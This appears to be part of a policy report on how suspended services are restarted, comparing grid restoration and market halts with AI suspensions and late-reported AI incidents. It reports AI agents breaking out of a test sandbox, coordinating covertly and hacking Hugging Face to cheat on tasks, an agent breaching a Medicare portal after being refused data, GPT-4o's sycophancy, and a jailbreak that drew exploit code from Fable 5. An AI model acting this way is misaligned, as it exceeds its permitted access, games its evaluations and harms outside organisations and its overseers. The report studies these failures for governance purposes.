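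After a large blackout, engineers can't switch everything back on at once, because supply and demand must stay in balance or the grid will fail again. They begin with "black start" power stations, which can start without outside electricity, and use them to start others. This creates separate islands of working grid, which they later join together.

Authority to restore the grid is split in the same way, between the companies that operate transmission lines and the regional bodies above them, called reliability coordinators. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has a standard for each. Under *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, each company rebuilds its own area according to its own plan, but restores its connections with other companies "under the direction of its Reliability Coordinator". Under *System Restoration Coordination* (2019), the coordinator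 sets the criteria for those connections. The split makes sense because a mistake inside one isolated section of the grid affects only that section, while a badly timed connection could bring down a neighbour that has just recovered.

The coordinator also has to approve each company's plan in advance. It must answer within 30 days and give reasons if it refuses. Because this review happens long before a blackout, a month's wait does little harm, and nobody has to wait for permission to start restoring power during one. The coordinator's own plan must include criteria for ending the emergency arrangement and handing authority back to the body that normally balances supply and demand.

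At least every five years, a company must verify its restoration plan through simulations, tests or analysis of real events. Each black-start station must prove at least every three years that it can start without power from the grid, and the coordinator runs two drills a year. These checks and drills give even a company that has never had a major blackout some evidence that it could recover from one.

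AI services lack two of the grid's advantages. Engineers can read an island's voltage and frequency from instruments, but no instrument shows whether a list of messages is in the right order. Many AI services also can't be divided into islands. The hospital's clinics share one configuration, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June had to cover every customer. Vendors can make such services divisible by giving each site its own switch and version. A fault in one clinic would then stay there, which would also ease Perrow's dilemma.

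The advance approval would be easier to copy. A hospital's AI committee could approve each clinic's restart plan at an ordinary meeting. The plan would specify who decides, which tests the tool must pass, how nurses work in the meantime, and which changes need the group's consent because they affect other clinics. A clinic could rehearse the plan twice a year by switching the sorting off for an hour and then restarting it.

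### Stock exchanges and the clock

American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading resumes after 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4 p.m. Exchanges adopted these thresholds after the Flash Crash of 2010, when the lowest threshold was 10% and the market fell by slightly less.

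Trading can resume without anyone certifying that prices are right, because the exchanges have nothing to repair. The pause gives investors time to read the news and decide what to buy or sell. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. That fits the idea that a pause calms the market, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without one.

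China had a much worse experience with a similar rule in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market reached the 7% limit within a few minutes of reopening after the first pause. Investors may have hurried to sell before the market closed, in which case the rule itself made the fall worse. The regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading.

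A timed restart suits few AI faults. A model that ranks chest pain below refill requests will still do so after a 15-minute pause. A pause might help when the fault comes from how systems react to one another, as with the German fuel-pricing algorithms, but the Chinese case shows the danger of reopening before conditions have changed.

An AI operator could still use a deadline for a more limited purpose. The person responsible for the restart might have two hours to approve it, refuse it, or ask for more time and give a reason. If they didn't answer in time, the system would stay off and the decision would go to someone else. This would keep one person's forgetfulness from prolonging the delay, without letting a dangerous system restart just because the deadline had passed.

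## AI services that were stopped and restored

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from customers around the world. Aviation regulators and grid companies had written their restart rules before they needed them, but nobody had written any for AI models. Fable 5 was restored after 19 days, and an unusual amount of detail about that period became public.

### Three days on the market

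Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend critical systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

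By 11 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the classifiers. Anthropic describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. It told Anthropic about the finding. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive then brought up the finding on a call with the White House about another matter, and described it to the Treasury Secretary the same day.

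On Friday 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic got a call at one o'clock giving it 90 minutes to take them down, with no details of the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. One of them called this "begging", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Both models were unavailable to everyone by 10 p.m.

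### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave a blunter account on X the next day, which Nolan summarises in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

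Officials may have had other worries. Semafor reported that they suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though it could not learn what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. If those reports are right, the Amazon finding was more the trigger for the order than the underlying reason, and no software patch could have resolved all of the government's concerns.

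### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that no AI company can make a model immune to jailbreaks. It also argued that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one such finding would stop all new releases if applied as a general standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

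Anthropic's later tests are the strongest part of its case. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

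These tests show that Amazon's technique released little that was new. The government had a better argument about the classifiers. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of them, so a gap mattered even if only harmless material had come through so far. Amazon's researchers had found one within two days, and officials couldn't know what a more determined team would find with more time. However, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

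In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. He insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026), and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, because this kind of letter doesn't require that. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is describing their view fairly, the government's own testers did not think the withdrawn product was badly protected.

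### Rozenshtein's legal critique

Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that its legal basis was at least plausible. American export law covers technology as well as goods, treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and allows the department to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation.

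Rozenshtein argues that the order's legality depends on what the government was controlling. A model's weights best fit the category of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question. A control on the weights would mostly affect the company's own foreign staff, possibly including the researchers it needed to fix the problem. Dangerous outputs might also count as controlled technology, since they could help someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. Remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export, and the House had passed a bill in January to change that. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to give it standards and a process.

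He was writing before the legal grounds became public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), written after they did, found the legal position weaker than he had. It cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. It also notes that one of the two powers cited in the letter concerns particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

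Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government therefore kept a power that no court had tested. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's release if they don't cooperate beforehand.

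### What customers and cloud platforms could do

Cloud platforms that sold Fable 5 had no say in its suspension. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon, which had found the fault and reported it to the government, then switched the model off for its own customers. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. American firms with only American staff also lost access, although the order did not bar their employees from using the model.

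Customers kept access to every other Claude model. Claude Marketplaces' newsletter *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026) reports that new sessions in Anthropic's own tools fell back to a default model or to Opus 4.8, while requests that other software sent to Fable 5 by name returned errors. Companies that had written the model's name into their programs had to change them before they would work again. The substitute cost half as much and was somewhat weaker, scoring 69% on one programming benchmark against Fable 5's 80%.

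The loss was mild, partly because the model had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. A British MP mentioned hospitals that were already using it, but three days is too short to redesign a ward's routine. The same order a year later could have done much more damage.

### The return in stages

The letter had not described the fault, so Anthropic had to negotiate over what would count as a repair. Its engineers were in Washington by Sunday. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build, and by Tuesday 16 June the talks were stuck. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 companies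 and federal agencies. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, who included some of the people best placed to fix the problem. The order had covered them for two weeks, as Rozenshtein had feared.

Mythos, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, was restored first. This makes sense because the government could check who the Mythos users were, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe with any user. But according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

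He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to find and deal with security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can bring back the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot the same day.

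The only technical change before the return was the new classifier, which stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that CAISI confirmed this figure, but Anthropic's own post says only that the centre tested the safeguards and found them strong. The figure is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to spot people probing the safeguards.

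The downside for users is harder to judge. Anthropic says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and hands them to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't say how many. Programmers are among the model's main customers, so even a small increase would affect many of them. An August update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cut unnecessary handovers on biology questions by about 85%. Those safeguards are separate, but the reduction suggests that the original settings were far stricter than necessary.

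The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again after tests of the whole redesigned system. In this case, the repair covered a single technique, and the rest of the agreement was promises about future conduct. A government that has lost trust in a company might reasonably want such promises, but they gave Anthropic no test it could pass once to settle the matter.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two and fairly high on the third, because the researchers had made an ordinary request. The scale could have given both sides a better basis for their argument on 12 June. But it is designed to rank faults and doesn't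 cover when a withdrawn model may return.

### Regulators in Italy, California and South Korea

Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, ten days after a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy, which it could do because a user's location is much easier to establish than their nationality.

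Less than two weeks later the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do. Most of it was due by 30 April, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check at sign-up. OpenAI had until the end of September to add a proper age verification system. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. The authority had also complained that ChatGPT made up facts about people. OpenAI could not fix this, so the authority accepted a right to have such information erased where correction was impossible. The stop lasted four weeks because the authority let OpenAI meet some conditions after the service returned. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said it would appeal.

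The driverless taxi company Cruise never resumed driverless service in California after the state suspended its permits. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, as Perez notes in a brief comparison with the aircraft groundings. The department set no end date and said it would reinstate the permits only when it was satisfied that Cruise had met its requirements.

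Within weeks of the suspension, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles had also accused Cruise of withholding footage of its car dragging a pedestrian, an accusation Cruise disputed at the time. Cruise could fix the software more easily than it could regain the department's trust. In 2024 it resumed testing in the Bay Area with human drivers, which its remaining permit allowed. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business that December, when the driverless permits were still suspended after more than 13 months.

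South Korea's privacy commission took a softer approach to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, in February 2025. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law and, on the commission's advice, removed its app from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission continued investigating and found in April that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a new privacy policy and a way for users to refuse some transfers of their data abroad. The commission treated the timing as DeepSeek's choice once the company had acted on some of the commission's recommendations. The pause in downloads lasted more than ten weeks, nearly four times as long as the Fable 5 suspension, but there was much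 less pressure to end it because it hardly affected existing users.

### A vendor's rollback and an operator's pause

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without needing anyone's permission. An update had made the model excessively flattering, and it praised bad ideas and encouraged users in their anger and doubts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce this behaviour, and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

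The company later said that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. As in the Claude Code episode, the tests missed the fault, which makes the vendor a poor judge of its own new version. Going back to the old version was much safer because hundreds of millions of people had already been using it. Lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o remained dangerously sycophantic, and some concerned deaths after the rollback. If the allegations are true, the rollback left a milder form of the same fault.

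Waymo's response to a power cut in San Francisco is the clearest case of an operator acting alone. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee, and a surge of requests delayed the replies. Cars stood still at junctions and added to the jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

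Waymo had not yet changed the software when it restarted service. A few days later it announced an update that would tell the cars about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Restarting first was defensible, since the hazard came from the blackout and had largely gone when the lights came back. Waymo could also monitor its whole fleet, whereas a hospital using another company's model cannot see every use of that model. Because Waymo was both the vendor and the operator of its driving software, it did not need another company's agreement to restart. Its authority was still limited, because the same California agencies that had suspended Cruise could have suspended Waymo.

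### The cases side by side

| Service | Who stopped it | Who allowed the return | Time out | Return conditions | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic, to comply with a US order | Commerce Secretary | 19 days | New classifier; promises on future conduct | None known |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | The same | Commerce Secretary | 14 days for approved US organisations | Approved list, then as for Fable 5 | None known |
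| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI, after the data protection authority's order | The authority, on published terms | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, right to object, age check; more due later | No second block; fine in 2024 |
| Cruise in California, 2023 | Motor vehicle department | Nobody | Over 13 months, then closure | The department's satisfaction | Driverless service never resumed |
| DeepSeek downloads in South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek, on the privacy commission's advice | DeepSeek, after partial compliance | 10 weeks | Revised privacy policy, choice over transfers | None known |
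| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | None; about 4 days of bad service | Return to the previous version | Update withdrawn; lawsuits allege milder flattery |
| Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | Waymo | Waymo | 1 day | Power restored; software change came later | Paused again on 25 December, for a flood warning |

The companies that decided for themselves restored service in a day or two, while those that needed a regulator's approval waited weeks or longer. Central authority doesn't necessarily explain the gap, because the regulators had the harder cases. Waymo was waiting for electricity and OpenAI could return to an earlier version that worked, while Cruise had to persuade officials that it was honest. Comparing the regulators' cases with one another controls best for difficulty, and the clearest difference among them is whether the company knew what it had to do. Italy published its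 terms within two weeks and OpenAI met them about two weeks later, whereas Anthropic spent its first week finding out what its terms were.

### What such cases can't show

Five restorations are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if the fault had not recurred after any of them, that would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 45%, since five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty at that rate (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Pooling these cases is also questionable, because a privacy notice, a jailbreak and a power cut have little in common.

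These cases are also the ones that reached the news. Waymo's pause is well known because its cars stopped in the road, where people could film them. If a hospital switched off a sorting tool and safely restarted it three hours later, only its own records would show it. The same would be true if it waited three weeks for a committee while nurses did the work by hand. Leaving out quick, safe restarts makes local decisions look worse than they are, and leaving out long waits makes committees look better than they are. Perez coded 1,213 incidents from a public database and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system, so there was no restart to study.

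Much of the record comes from people with a stake in it. Anthropic chose the eight models for its comparison and ran the tests, and the officials who answered did so mostly anonymously. The government has not published whatever it knew about Chinese access.

Nobody knows what a different decision-maker would have done. If Anthropic had made the choice, Fable 5 would presumably have stayed on sale, perhaps with a patch. The closest comparison is the eight other models that could produce the same exploit. They stayed on sale throughout and no known disaster followed, so Amazon's technique would probably have done little harm on Fable 5 in those 19 days. This comparison doesn't cover a wider jailbreak, which might have given users access to capabilities that Mythos 5 had and those eight models lacked.

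## AI incidents that were escalated late or not at all

News of the Fable 5 bypass went from Amazon's researchers to the White House within days. In two other incidents that summer, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers, and the people who most needed to know found out weeks after the first signs.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, largely to try to cheat on the test.

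Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, which the company announced on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed a problem only on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity inside its own network. On 20 July, its investigators concluded that the intruders at Hugging Face were probably OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

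OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four days from Hugging Face's announcement, to recognise that the agents were its own. OpenAI's published timeline has no entries between 13 and 19 July, so the announcement doesn't seem to have prompted the company to search its records.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it had made the connection, but its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that the agents had turned an internal software service into a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

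Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed that service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' access. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents found a new way onto the internet, and by 11 July they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

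The decision to restart the test was based on incomplete information. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Its responders had identified the board eight days before those leaders took charge of the outage. Without that information, the leaders treated the problem as a security hole and closed it.

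After the restart, the agents faced the same tasks and had the same incentive to look for another way to break out. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible.

The decision to restart was a good case for review by someone with a wider view. Leaving the internal test off for another week would have delayed some research but kept no customers waiting, whereas a faulty restart could harm outsiders. A reviewer who had asked the May and June teams what they had seen would have learned that agents were cooperating and had already reached the internet.

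The on-call staff have a reasonable defence, because a hacking test sets off alerts that look like hacking. The agents also got out on 8 July through a flaw that nobody knew about, so better-informed leaders might still have restarted the test, though they would have had reason to watch the agents more closely. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

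### The investigations, California and the EU

Besides Hugging Face and JFrog, OpenAI notified other services whose accounts the agents had used. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also took the model mainly responsible out of use and delayed some training runs.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's full report. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. Perez notes that these reports replaced an initial account in which a single system had strayed in pursuit of its goal. This change is a reason to have outsiders investigate and to treat first reports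 as provisional.

OpenAI chose to commission the outside investigation. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara describes such voluntary investigations as useful but too limited in scope to answer some important questions.

California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The agents caused no deaths, injuries or enormous financial damage, so only the criterion covering models that deceive their developers came close to applying. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but it would still be hard to show the increase in catastrophic risk needed to trigger mandatory reporting.

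The EU did receive a report, although lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to file one. The AI Office judged it insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI also reported a separate incident, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman's response that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when that report arrived.

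### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicines. After being refused some data, it got into a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the data were aggregates and that the government believes the agent saw no personal information.

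OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing the activity of models in training. It had begun this review after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion either, since the government learned of it from OpenAI.

OpenAI waited another 30 days before telling the government, on 10 September. It emailed a general address that security researchers use to report flaws and that staff reportedly check once a day, although it had better contacts in the government. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Australia's deputy prime minister travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders.

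The company had wanted to finish its internal investigation first. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that its response had not been good enough. He said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Faster detection probably helped, but public anger over the first case must have helped too.

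Google was also slow to disclose an incident in which, according to Fischer and Presta, its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### What the Australian government accepted

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review with the country's cyber and AI agencies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of them and notes that the government has not published the findings behind them.

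The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The fourth is to explore ways to encourage timely reports, including reports of near misses, for example by protecting companies that make them. The eighth is to consider changing criminal law, for example by making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's own AI model.

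The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, presented mandatory reporting as settled, although the recommendation only asks the government to consider it. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he plans a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the legislation should reach Parliament next year. OpenAI and Anthropic had told Parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that reporting to the government was voluntary for now.

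### Where each chain broke

OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' behaviour in May, June and July, before the Hugging Face break-in, but misclassified it. The on-call staff treated the message board as part of a test and the leaders treated the outage as a security fault, so nobody treated the events as one incident of agents escaping control. Hugging Face could see the intruders but could not identify their owner. Once OpenAI knew whose they were, it told outsiders promptly.

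In Australia, the first failure was that the activity went undetected for 54 days. Attribution was easy because OpenAI found the activity in its own records. The second failure was the decision to wait 30 days before telling the government.

Reporting deadlines would have helped much more in the Australian case than in the Hugging Face one. If OpenAI had been subject to a 15-day limit from 11 August, as in California's law, Australia would have heard by 26 August. With a 72-hour limit, it would have heard by 14 August. Neither limit would have affected the first 54 days. In the Hugging Face case, even if the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, the day the agents got back online, and a regulator would have had to read the report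 and respond within three days to prevent the break-in.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief is aimed at the reporting laws of American states and the EU. Its recommendations address some of these failures better than others.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Classification | The events of 5 July could have been reportable before any outsider suffered harm |
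| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Classification | OpenAI could not have treated the Hugging Face incident as exempt because it began in a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Understanding the cause | METR and Redwood's work would not have depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to attribute agents | Attribution | Hugging Face might have known whom to call before 16 July |
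| Specify which data developers must preserve | Late detection | Little in these cases, as OpenAI had kept enough to find the Medicare access weeks later |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Decision to tell outsiders | OpenAI might have sent Australia its preliminary findings in August |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Repair | Someone outside OpenAI would have checked that the repair went beyond closing the hole |

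The second recommendation conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had connected the break-in with an OpenAI test, so the exclusion may be out of date.

Attribution is hard to achieve by regulation alone, because an agent working through someone else's account may carry no sign of its developer. It would be easier for every developer to search its own records whenever a company announces an attack that looks like the work of AI. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records, and one of its executives told the Australian committee that it had found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

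None of the seven recommendations directly addresses the failure that preceded the restart of 7 July. Reporting laws specify when a company must inform a government, but OpenAI's on-call staff needed to inform their own leaders. OpenAI does plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response. A central team would help if the people running tests tell it about odd behaviour that has not yet broken anything. A simple rule could require whoever restarts a system to first collect every earlier alert about it, including those that staff dismissed.

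### The case against wider reporting

One objection to making developers report every near miss is that officials would have little chance of spotting the serious ones. OpenAI says "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in an unintended way, is common in training. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, is already busy. It issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in the past year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

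A narrower reporting rule would deal with much of this. Developers could report only cases in which an agent reaches a network or system that its test did not allow. This would cover the late May events and both break-ins but leave out ordinary cheating. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many reports even this rule would produce. Regulators could also require reports only for serious cases and take the rest through a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines this combination in its study of nine safety-critical industries. In American aviation, for instance, pilots can report close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

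Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes less far, stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI still faced an investigation after sending a report it may not have been required to send. Another company in its position might decide not to report.

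Australia's review suggests protection for companies that report and criminal penalties for some that fail to prevent harm. The two can work together if the protection covers what a company discloses but not what it did. Prosecutors could then still bring a case, but they would have to build it from other evidence. A company that expected prosecution would still have some reason to keep quiet, so there must also be a penalty for late reporting.

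The third objection is that the receiving agency may be too small to use the reports. Experts quoted by The Straits Times want more money and staff for Australia's AI Safety Institute and its Office of AI, which the government created only in July. The worry that reporting takes staff away from repairs also has some official support. *a harder target*, by the commentator geomastery, cites an Australian government review that concedes this for cyber staff.

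These are good reasons to fund the agencies and keep the first report short, but they don't excuse the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI had already held back the notice for 30 days, and an inbox that staff check once a day adds at most one more. A duty officer with a published telephone number would cost a government very little.

### The dismissed safety researchers

Reporting also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to people outside the company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

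The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can need outside evaluators and still have good reason to control what its staff send them. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages can't judge whether the three went too far. It is also not publicly clear whether the dispute had anything to do with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may be slower to raise concerns with one.

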